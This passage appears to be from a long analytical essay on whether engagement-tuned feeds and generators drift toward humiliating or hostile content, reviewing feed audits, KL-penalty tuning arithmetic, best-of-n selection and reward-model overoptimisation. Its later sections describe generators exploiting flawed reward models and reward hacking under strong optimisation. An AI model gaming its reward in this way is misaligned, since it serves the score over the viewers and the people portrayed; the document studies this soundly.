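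The closest evidence is about schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune. In *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere*, AlDahoul, Tarar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.06 million Facebook comments on nine American, British and Indian news outlets' reports of misfortune between 2015 and 2024. Three language models classified each comment by majority vote, and the results matched human labels for 96% of a sample of 200. About 26% of the comments expressed pleasure or mockery, another 31% were hostile without any sign of enjoyment, and 14% were sympathetic.

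Gloating made up 30.5% of comments when a post presented the misfortune as the person's own doing and 20.3% when it presented the person as an innocent victim. Much of that gap reflected the type of event, and adjusting for event and target reduced it to 3.6 percentage points. Scandals, defeats and accidents drew considerably more gloating than deaths, and public figures drew somewhat more than ordinary people. The overall rate was nearly the same in the three countries.

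When AlDahoul and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over the same comments, 29% of those it labelled neutral were gloating. Many of these gloating comments were just laughing emojis or remarks about karma.

The study shows that an audience for humiliation exists, but not that humiliation draws more engagement than other content. It measures the mix of comments on each post, and a post can have a high proportion of gloating comments but few comments in total. It also includes no posts about good fortune for comparison. The news reports themselves were not necessarily degrading, since the mockery it counted came from readers.

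The pattern suggests that an engagement-tuned generator might come to portray people as deserving their humiliation. A newspaper has to wait for a public figure to fall, but a generator can invent both the arrogance and the fall. The waiter could sneer at a customer just before dropping the tray, so that the jeering seems deserved. None of these studies tested whether such a clip would hold viewers longer. Adding the sneer would also make the clip harder to classify, because a story about a bully getting his comeuppance is partly a criticism of his behavior.

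Evidence about online shaming and humiliation on television has similar problems. Rathje and colleagues mention that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, worried about the popularity of "dunking", or mocking one's enemies, but his concern doesn't show whether dunking increases engagement. Viewing figures for a talent show that broadcasts dreadful auditions wouldn't show whether humiliation attracts viewers either, because the show also offers music, a contest and suspense about the result. To isolate the effect of the humiliation, a broadcaster would have to show a similar audience the same programme without it.

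### What degrading clips would have to beat

In most of these comparisons, negative content had weak competition. Upworthy's negative headlines competed with other headlines for the same story. Rathje and colleagues compared posts that named opponents with posts that didn't, many of which were presumably routine political announcements. Degrading clips from a video generator would also have to compete with clips of kittens, practical jokes, beautiful strangers and dangerous stunts.

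Some kinds of content that aren't negative also seem to spread well. In Berger and Milkman's analysis, awe and practical usefulness each raised an article's chance of making the most e-mailed list by 30%, almost as much as anger did. Rathje and Van Bavel conclude that high-arousal negative content usually spreads best, but they list studies of newspaper articles, advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology in which positive content did better. They note that these exceptions are from outside politics. A feed of entertaining clips is mostly outside politics too, so the large effects that Rathje and colleagues found may be a poor guide to it.

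Whether degrading portrayals of people must hold viewers longer than all other content, or only longer than other portrayals of people, depends on whether the judges count their share of the whole feed or their share of clips showing people. Suppose dog rescues hold viewers for 14 seconds, humiliating clips for 11, and other clips of people for 10. The dog rescues would eventually crowd out the humiliating clips, but the humiliating share of the clips that still showed people would keep rising.

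Degrading clips also usually have other qualities that attract viewers. The waiter's clip is funny and a little suspenseful, and a sexual fake is erotic, so either could do well for reasons unrelated to degradation. An experimenter could separate these effects by making three versions of the same clip. In one, the waiter drops the tray and the diners jeer. In another, he drops it and people laugh with him as they help him pick up the plates. In the third, he wobbles the length of the room but keeps hold of the tray. If the jeering version held viewers longest across many such sets of clips, that would support the first premise for this kind of humiliation. If the near miss did, a generator tuned on watch time would learn to produce near misses instead.

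## Do feeds ranked by engagement show more hostility?

The argument's second premise is that if degrading portrayals draw more engagement, systems optimised for engagement will produce or promote more of them. Social media feeds are the best place to test this, because platforms have ranked them by predicted engagement for years. Nobody appears to have counted degrading portrayals in these feeds, but researchers have measured stand-ins such as anger, hostility toward political opponents, uncivil language and posts that stir up conflict.

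### How to compare two feeds

A platform that ranks by engagement predicts how likely a user is to engage with each available post, for example by liking it, replying to it or watching its video. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's system used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

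To test whether ranking increases hostility, an auditor collects a user's ranked feed and, at the same time, a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts the user follows. The user's choice of accounts shapes both feeds, so a difference between them must come from what the platform promotes, hides or adds from accounts the user doesn't follow. Hostility in the ranked feed alone is weak evidence about the ranking, because someone who follows a dozen angry commentators will see angry posts in any order.

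The chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, though, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* makes this criticism of chronological feeds on Facebook, which don't penalise hyperactive attention-seekers. Milli and colleagues add that people may have learned to write what the ranking rewards, and that users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. Both would raise hostility in the chronological feed, so the comparison could understate the effect of ranking.

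### Anger on Twitter

Milli and colleagues ran their audit over two weeks in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about the author's emotions, the user's own emotions and, for political tweets, whether the author was expressing hostility toward the opposing side.

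Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger and out-group animosity than tweets in the chronological feed. Anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed (based on how much tweets in the chronological feed varied), and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone. Out-group animosity was 0.24 higher. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared with 38%.

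After reading tweets from the ranked feed, users felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but happier too. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety, because they reasoned that platforms keep whichever algorithm brings people back.

Both the readers' judgments and separate labels from GPT-4, a language model, showed more hostility in the ranked feed, so the result doesn't depend on the readers being oversensitive. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, but the algorithm increased animosity for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. These results are good evidence for the second premise as it applies to political hostility. Even in the chronological feed, which wasn't ranked by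 engagement, 38% of the political tweets contained hostility.

### What the same users wanted to see

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users rated tweets in the ranked feed very slightly higher than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform. So engagement and stated preference diverged on politics, where the algorithm increased anger the most.

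The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and fewer expressed out-group animosity.

Almost all of this improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common as before. Users evidently disliked attacks on their own side more than attacks on the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

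A company that tuned its video generator on surveys might get a similar result. Viewers who have waited tables might reject the restaurant clip, while everyone else might be happy to see more like it. If most viewers liked the clip, average survey scores would do little to protect waiters. Milli and colleagues found that when tweets tied on stated preference, choosing the ones without out-group animosity greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. But their pool of tweets was tiny, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

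Other research also finds a gap between what people choose and what they endorse. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people find the "actual" recommendations more tempting and enjoyable, but feel that the "ideal" ones are a better use of their time. They are also more willing to pay for a service that offers the ideal recommendations and to use it again. A company would miss this if it measured only clicks, but might detect it by measuring return visits over several months.

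*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The participants blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. When they built a feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and found the result more satisfying. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the interviews help explain the gap but don't show how common it is. The study also concerns whether sources are reliable, and reliable sources can still humiliate people.

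### Which accounts gained

The Twitter audit compared tweets, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm favoured hostile posts as such or certain people who happened to write them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data by account. It matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed.

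News organisations reached far fewer participants in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer, and the *New York Times* reached 33 fewer. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, reached 179 participants in the ranked feed and 94 in the chronological one. Most of the other accounts with large gains belonged to provocateurs and influencers, although accounts posting curiosities and funny videos also gained.

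Efstratiou and colleagues then examined which kinds of accounts gained exposure, using 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. A language model labelled each tweet as "agitating" if it stirred up controversy or conflict. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets gained exposure, while accounts that posted more political tweets lost it. The same statistical model included both features, so the results suggest that the ranking favoured conflict and that politics alone was a disadvantage. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for agitation, verification and attention from Musk.

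Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained considerably more exposure than others, and this was the strongest association of all. We can't tell from the data whether his attention caused the gain, he replied to accounts that were already rising, or the company favoured his circle. In any of these cases, part of what looks like a reward for hostility may be a reward for being close to Musk.

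The labels are also rough. They agreed only moderately well with one researcher's judgements on 200 tweets, and the model was given only the text, without images. "Agitating" is a less precise measure of degradation than out-group animosity is, because a calm post about abortion may start an argument without demeaning anyone.

### When replies count for more than likes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which engagement signals might lead a ranking away from what users care about. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants ranked their own values using a standard list of 19, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and the researchers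 worked out which values made a post more likely to reach "For You", X's ranked feed.

The researchers compared the resulting lists using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The correlation between users' own values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, this correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

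Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* explains the mismatch by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's results are narrower than that. Members of both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Only replies were different:

| Engagement signal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
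| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The figures are correlations between users' own values and the values in posts they engaged with. Republicans tended to reply to posts that slightly matched their values, while Democrats tended to reply to posts that slightly opposed theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the algorithm counts the reply as interest, and it then shows them more such posts.

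The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and if 6.8% were replies, that is only about 65. The study is also observational, as its authors stress. X may have contained more right-wing posts for Democrats to argue with, or Democrats may have been more willing to argue. The algorithm may also have promoted conservative posts for reasons unrelated to replies, such as the attention from Musk that Efstratiou and colleagues measured. A clash of values also isn't the same as hostility, since a post praising obedience may annoy someone who prizes freedom without insulting anyone.

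Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people to get a response). Bier said that X changed the predictor in July 2026 to favour replies to friends' posts, and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the problem came from a single weight, and X could fix it while keeping engagement as its goal.

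In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant giving more weight to comments, reactions and reshares. Facebook staff warned that the change was rewarding outrage, according to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, released in 2021. Some European political parties had told the company that they were posting more negative material because of the change. Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. These documents are weaker evidence than an audit because they don't compare two feeds at the same time, but they describe people changing what they post to suit the ranking, which a two-week audit can't capture.

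### Turning off the ranking at Meta

Around the 2020 American election, researchers at Meta and outside academics ran experiments on the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

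On Facebook, users with chronological feeds saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes a news report in the journal *Science* that puts the fall in hateful and intolerant content at almost half. But users with chronological feeds on both platforms also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Two related experiments on Facebook changed other parts of the feed and also had mixed effects on its content.

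| Change to the feed | Uncivil content | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order (Guess and colleagues) | Less on Facebook | More political and untrustworthy content |
| No reshared posts (Platformer) | More | Less political news and less news from untrustworthy sources |
| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources (Platformer) | Less | Less from sources that repeatedly post misinformation |

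The uncivil-content result in the last row comes from the experiment's own report, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The result for reshared posts is the most surprising, because resharing is how posts go viral. Removing these posts also removed a lot of news, so arguments between users may have made up a larger share of what remained. Whatever the reason, a feature that increases engagement doesn't always increase incivility.

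Besides maximising engagement, Meta's ranking demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, which helps explain why untrustworthy content increased when the researchers turned the ranking off. Platformer adds that Meta had emergency measures in place during the election to show people better news. The experiment therefore compared engagement ranking and its safeguards with a feed that lacked both. Facebook's ranked feed still showed more incivility, which supports the second premise. The premise's weakness is that this result depends on the platform. Guess and colleagues report the reduction in incivility only for Facebook and not for Instagram, which is closer to a feed of short videos.

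The experiments are better known for finding that three months of chronological feeds did not significantly change how polarised people were, what they knew about politics or how they felt about the other party. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, cited the results as further evidence that the platforms alone do little political harm. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic team, replied that the papers did not support all of Meta's statements.

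*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why turning off a ranking may reveal little about its effects. In 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who switched from chronological to ranked moved toward conservative positions on several issues, while those who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the ranking was gone. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, though a separate experiment did change those feelings by moving hostile posts up or down X's feed.

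This dispute matters less here than it does for democracy, because the second premise concerns what a system shows people and can be true even if nobody's opinions change. The results on attitudes bear more on whether tuning would reinforce itself by changing viewers' tastes. If months of ranked posts leave people's feelings about their opponents unchanged, a generator's clips probably wouldn't give viewers a growing taste for contempt either, so tuning would be limited to the taste they already have.

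### From choosing posts to making them

Unlike a generator, a ranking algorithm depends on what people post, and those people have their own reasons for posting and may stop if they get bored, lose an account or become ashamed. A small group of users may write most of the hostile posts on a platform, in which case the platform could remove much of the hostility by acting against that group. The equivalent step for a company with a generator would be to change the generator itself.

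A shortage of hostile tweets probably didn't limit how many Twitter's algorithm showed. Each user in the audit saw ten ranked tweets, and Twitter had more than enough hostile political tweets to fill all ten places. Yet fewer than half of the political tweets it selected were hostile. Other kinds of tweet must have scored well too, or rules outside the engagement score must have limited the hostile ones. So a generator wouldn't necessarily drift further than a feed just because it has no shortage of material. If it were tuned on the same score, its hostile output would still compete with other kinds of material, which the generator could also improve.

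Entertainment may be the strongest competitor to hostility for space in a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that it made up 52% of posts in X's ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one. Posts by political activists made up 27% and 22%, a smaller difference in percentage points but a similar proportional increase. The researchers didn't measure hostility, and an entertaining post can be cruel. Still, a ranking that stirs up political conflict can also fill the feed with jokes and sport, which are more like the imagined company's clips of waiters and dogs.

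Some of the advantage hostile posts have may not transfer to generated clips. People reply to a politician or an activist partly because there is someone to argue with, and followers share a leader's insult partly because the leader wrote it. An invented diner who jeers at an invented waiter has no followers and can't reply to viewers. A generated clip that mocks a real senator would keep more of the advantage, since viewers already have feelings about the senator. So the audits are a better guide to what might happen to portrayals of real public figures than of invented people.

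However, generators would adapt much faster than human suppliers. The European parties that changed their posts after 2018 had to notice what was doing well, decide to imitate it and accept the damage to their reputations. Other parties might have refused. The imagined company's nightly loop could make a similar adjustment by morning without anyone deciding to. That speed could also help the company correct course, because fixing the score would start to change the clips just as quickly, whereas Facebook had to wait for people to unlearn their habits.

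The most direct link between ranked feeds and generative media is that a company could take the model its feed uses to predict likes, replies and watch time and use it as the reward model for a generator. If that model scores hostile posts higher, the generator would be trained toward hostility. But the model was trained on posts people made, so its predictions may be wrong for clips unlike anything people have posted. A humiliating clip might score highly because it resembles popular posts about hated politicians, even if viewers would scroll past it.

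## How tuning can turn a small advantage into a large shift

The argument's third premise is that tuning makes a generator produce more of whatever scores higher. Suppose a company's reward model scores degrading clips slightly higher than other clips, and the company trains its generator on those scores. If the training includes a KL penalty, a simple formula gives the mix of clips that the generator moves toward.

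### From reward to share of output

Training with a KL penalty seeks the highest value of the average reward minus b times the distance from the original generator, where b is the weight of the penalty. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more often the tuned generator makes its outputs than the original did. The more an output's share has already grown, the more a further increase costs. Growth stops when that cost matches the gain in reward, which gives the optimum that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

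p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of output y, p(y) is its probability after tuning, r(y) is its reward, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that a training method for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, is designed to reach the same optimum, so the formula applies beyond text.

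If every degrading clip gets a reward D higher than every other clip, tuning multiplies the odds of a degrading clip by exp(D/b). Suppose 2% of clips are degrading at the start, so the odds are 2 to 98. When D/b is 1, the odds grow 2.7 times and the share of degrading clips rises to about 5%. When D/b is 3, the odds grow 20 times and the share reaches 29%. When D/b is 5, they grow 148 times and the share reaches 75%. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) summarize the pattern by saying that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

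*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used this kind of objective to train a model that writes advertisements. Its reward model learned to predict which of two advertisements had the higher click rate. In a reward model of this type, a gap of D means that the higher-scoring item should win with odds of exp(D) to 1. If degrading clips beat other clips in 55 of every 100 comparisons, D is only about 0.2. A penalty weight of 0.2 then makes D/b equal to 1, and a weight of 0.04 makes it 5. GX-Chen and colleagues mention 0.001 as an example of a low weight, which would make D/b equal to 200. Real training may stop well before the optimum, so these figures indicate the direction of the shift but may overstate its size.

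The example assumes all degrading clips are equally attractive. If half had no advantage and the other half had an advantage of 2D, the average would still be D, but at a D/b of 3 the degrading share would reach 80% instead of 29%. This is because a class of clips grows mainly through its most attractive members. Studies that report the average effect of negative words or hostile posts could therefore understate how strongly tuning would favor the most gripping examples. Variation among the competing clips would increase their share in the same way.

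### Picking the best of several

A company can apply similar pressure without any training. In best-of-n selection, software generates n candidates, scores them with a reward model and publishes only the highest-scoring one. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou chooses push notifications this way. A language model writes several notifications for a video in different styles, and a reward model picks the one that should get the most clicks.

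If degrading clips always scored higher than others, the top-scoring clip would be degrading whenever at least one candidate was degrading. If 2% of clips are degrading at the start, that happens 18% of the time with 10 candidates, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. These are upper limits, because in practice some ordinary clips would score higher than some degrading ones.

Picking the best of n clips also limits how far the output can drift, because no clip can become more than n times as common as it was. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the KL distance from the original output as log n − (n − 1)/n. That distance is 1.4 for ten candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand. A company that picks the best of four clips is therefore much less exposed to drift than one that retrains its generator with a weak penalty.

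### When something else is more gripping

In the example so far, only degrading clips have an advantage. Suppose suspenseful clips also start at 2%, with an advantage 20% larger than that of degrading clips.

| D/b | Degrading clips, no rival | Degrading clips, with suspense as a rival | Suspenseful clips | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
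| 3 | 29% | 19% | 35% | 46% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 12% | 88% | Under 0.1% |

*The last three columns describe the case with suspense as a rival.*

The degrading share rises to a peak of about 25%, then falls back below 2% by the time D/b reaches 20. It falls because the rival eventually raises the average reward above what degrading clips earn, as in the dog rescue example. Best-of-n selection produces a similar rise and fall. If suspense always beats degradation and both always beat everything else, the degrading share is 15% with 10 candidates, 23% with 50 and 12% with 100.

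Strong tuning therefore favours the single most effective way of getting attention, and the second most effective may become as rare as the least effective. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a version of this for language models that solve problems by different strategies. Once the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to the penalty weight, the model puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one outcome to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

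This is a serious objection to the third premise, but it applies only if a company tunes hard. At a D/b of 5, degrading clips are twelve times as common as before, even though suspense is more popular. A company might well stop around there, because a feed in which 88% of clips are suspenseful would be tedious.

Suspense and humiliation can also appear in the same clip, as when the waiter wobbles the length of the room before he drops the tray and the diners jeer. Suppose 2% of suspenseful clips are degrading, the same rate as among other clips, and a clip with both features earns both rewards. Suspense then doesn't reduce the degrading share, which returns to 75% at a D/b of 5. The rewards probably wouldn't add up in full, because viewers' attention is limited. Still, a rival feature like suspense reduces degrading portrayals only to the extent that it takes their place.

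### Different winners for different viewers

Personalisation can keep several kinds of clip in circulation because the formula then applies to each viewer separately. Suppose the two advantages are swapped for one viewer in five, who finds degradation more gripping than suspense. At a D/b of 10, degrading clips make up 88% of what those viewers see and 12% of what everyone else sees, for an average of 27%. Stronger tuning would bring the average down toward 20%, because a fifth of viewers would see almost only degrading clips and the rest would see almost none. A single generator tuned on everyone's average would eventually stop producing degrading clips, because most viewers prefer suspense.

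Kuaishou's notifications show how context can preserve variety. When Bie and colleagues had the reward model pick the best notification for each video, it chose suspense for 11.8% of videos, emotion for 10.8%, plot for 13.6% and practical advice for 9%. The best style evidently depended on the video. But the model was choosing among styles the engineers had asked for, and the winners were not used for more training. Another round of training on them might have narrowed the mix.

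### What the starting generator can make

Tuning can't reward clips that the generator never makes, and in the formula a probability of zero stays at zero. But a rare class of clips can still grow to half the output. This takes a D/b of 3.9 for a class that starts at 2%, and 9.2 for one that starts at one clip in 10,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a case of this kind, in which a reward model wrongly prefers a rare class of bad outputs. The reward model looks nearly faultless when checked on ordinary samples, because they rarely include the outputs it gets wrong. Strong training then concentrates the generator on those outputs. A company that tested its reward model on a few hundred typical clips could miss a preference for humiliation in the same way.

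A rare clip has to be generated before it can be rewarded. The imagined company makes 100 clips a day, so it would see a one-in-10,000 clip about once every 100 days, and one long watch time might not change the generator much. But a weight update based on one output also affects others. Huang and colleagues found that when training made one solution to a maths problem more likely, it tended to do the same for other solutions that used the same method. Similarly, rewarding mildly embarrassing clips could make jeering ones more likely before the generator had produced any.

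If two outputs earn equal rewards, tuning keeps their relative frequency the same as in the original generator, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. So if a scene of people jeering in a restaurant and one of people applauding hold viewers equally long, the tuned generator will produce them in the same ratio as the original did.

### One round or many

A KL penalty penalizes the tuned generator for differing from an earlier version, called the reference model. If the company always uses the first generator as the reference, the output settles at the optimum for the chosen penalty. If it uses yesterday's generator instead, each night's change starts from the last one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* warns that repeatedly updating the reference model can make the effect accumulate.

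Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive this effect exactly for a generator that learns only from its own outputs after people have picked their favourites. When people choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to a single run of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. If a type of output started with a 2% share, an advantage of 0.1 would raise that share to only 2.2% after one round, but to 75% after 50 rounds if nothing else had an advantage. For the imagined company to go from three humiliating clips in 60 to 30 in 60 over a year, the odds of a clip being humiliating would have to grow by only 0.8% a night. With so few clips a day, chance could easily outweigh an advantage that small and push the share up or down.

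Adding original material to each round of training limits the shift. In the same model, with an advantage of 0.1 per round, the degrading share settles at about 2.2% if half the training data comes from the original source and about 12% if a tenth does. With no original data, it keeps rising toward 100%. Operators who keep copying last week's most successful content are roughly in this last situation, unless they also keep trying new ideas.

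Viewers' tastes may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the model so that viewers come to prefer whatever the generator shows them. Without original data, an item with a large enough head start can take over completely, even if another might have done so under different starting conditions. This lock-in would favour clips that are already common, so it might work against a class that starts at 2%. With enough original data, the system settles into a single stable mix. The assumption that exposure changes preferences is doubtful for political hostility, since months of ranked feeds did little to change how people felt about their opponents.

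### When the reward model is wrong

The calculations above assume the reward is accurate, but a reward model's errors matter more as a company tunes its generator harder. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

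*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used newer models to examine how much data a given amount of tuning requires. In its theory, the distance a developer can usefully move from the original model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, would only about double that distance. Image generators can also be tuned too far. In *GARDO* (2025), an image generator tuned without a KL penalty scored well on its reward but poorly on other measures of quality and on variety.

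Errors in the reward model could push the share of degrading content in either direction. Tuning on a model that overrates humiliation would produce more of it than viewers want, while tuning on one that overrates shouting might fill the feed with harmless noise. Bie and colleagues held off on using reinforcement learning at Kuaishou because it could exploit the extra clicks that idols' names and specific numbers attract. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n selection also leads to reward hacking once n is large.

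The usual remedy is to collect fresh judgements on the tuned model's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. The imagined company does something similar whenever it records a new day's watch times. The new data would correct a reward model that wrongly predicted longer watch times for humiliating clips. But if viewers really do watch those clips for longer, better data would only make the drift more reliable.

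### Creators who compete for viewers

Competition is another source of pressure. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement through quality, which takes more effort, or through tricks that take less. In one example, the trick is offensive or sensational language. Viewers dislike the tricks and won't watch an item if they would rather do something else. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item they would still watch.

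Suppose viewers accept up to two units of offensiveness in a clip with no quality, and two more for each unit of quality. A creator who wants to use four units of offensiveness then needs one unit of quality to keep them watching. In this model, creators raise both together, so the best-made clips are also the most offensive. AI tools that make quality easier to achieve could therefore lead creators to use more offensive material.

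The researchers looked for this pattern in the tweets from the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, using anger as a proxy for offensiveness and likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets did get more likes in the ranked feed, but the correlation was weak (0.13), and weaker for non-political tweets (0.05). Likes are a poor measure of quality, so the result may show only that anger attracts likes.

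In the model, viewers' tolerance does limit how offensive clips become, because creators gain nothing from a clip that viewers refuse to watch. Competition pushes content up to that limit. If all viewers have the same tolerance and would be content with clips made without any effort, they end up worse off than if the platform had recommended clips at random. If tolerance varies, the most tolerant viewers can receive the most offensive clips. With enough variety among viewers, a platform that ranks by quality can get more engagement than one that ranks by engagement, which gives it a commercial reason for restraint. All of this assumes that viewers dislike the tricks, so their tolerance sets no limit where they enjoy seeing someone humiliated.

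### The person the score leaves out

Immorlica and colleagues' model includes gains and losses for creators, viewers and the platform, but not for the person in the clip. Every reward described above also leaves that person out. An engagement signal records what viewers do, so if the waiter were real and lost his job over the clip, r(y) would stay the same. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction.

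Meta's advertising model is a real example. Its training objective combines a reward for predicted clicks with a KL penalty and a length penalty. Jiang and colleagues treat each click or failure to click as feedback from a person who saw the advertisement. People depicted in the advertisement give no feedback unless they also happen to see it. The engineers added the length penalty because they could see that the model tended to write too much. Someone would similarly have to notice degrading portrayals and add a term to the objective to discourage them.

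The KL penalty is no substitute for protecting the people portrayed, because it only discourages changes from the original mix of outputs. If 2% of the original clips were degrading, the penalty would discourage a fall to zero as well as a rise.

Some of the people a clip demeans will be in the audience, but other viewers' extra watch time can easily outweigh their reaction. Suppose 98 of every 100 viewers watch the jeering restaurant for two seconds longer than usual, while the two who have waited tables leave ten seconds early. Total watch time rises by 176 seconds. Even if those two also complained, a score based on watch time would not change.

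More accurate reward models wouldn't solve this. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second gap, between the labels a reward model learns from and what people intend. Harm to the waiter falls in that gap, because even perfect predictions of watch time wouldn't measure it. If the waiter is invented, nobody can recognise himself and ask the company to take the clip down, but real waiters may still have to serve customers who found it funny.

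## Experiments on models trained to win an audience

Several research teams have tuned models on an audience's approval, or on a prediction of it, and recorded what else changed in the output. These experiments test the third premise more directly than arithmetic can. The teams measured populist language, invented statistics, answers to personality tests, agreement with extreme opinions and the sexualisation of women, but none counted degrading portrayals.

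### Competing for buyers, votes and likes

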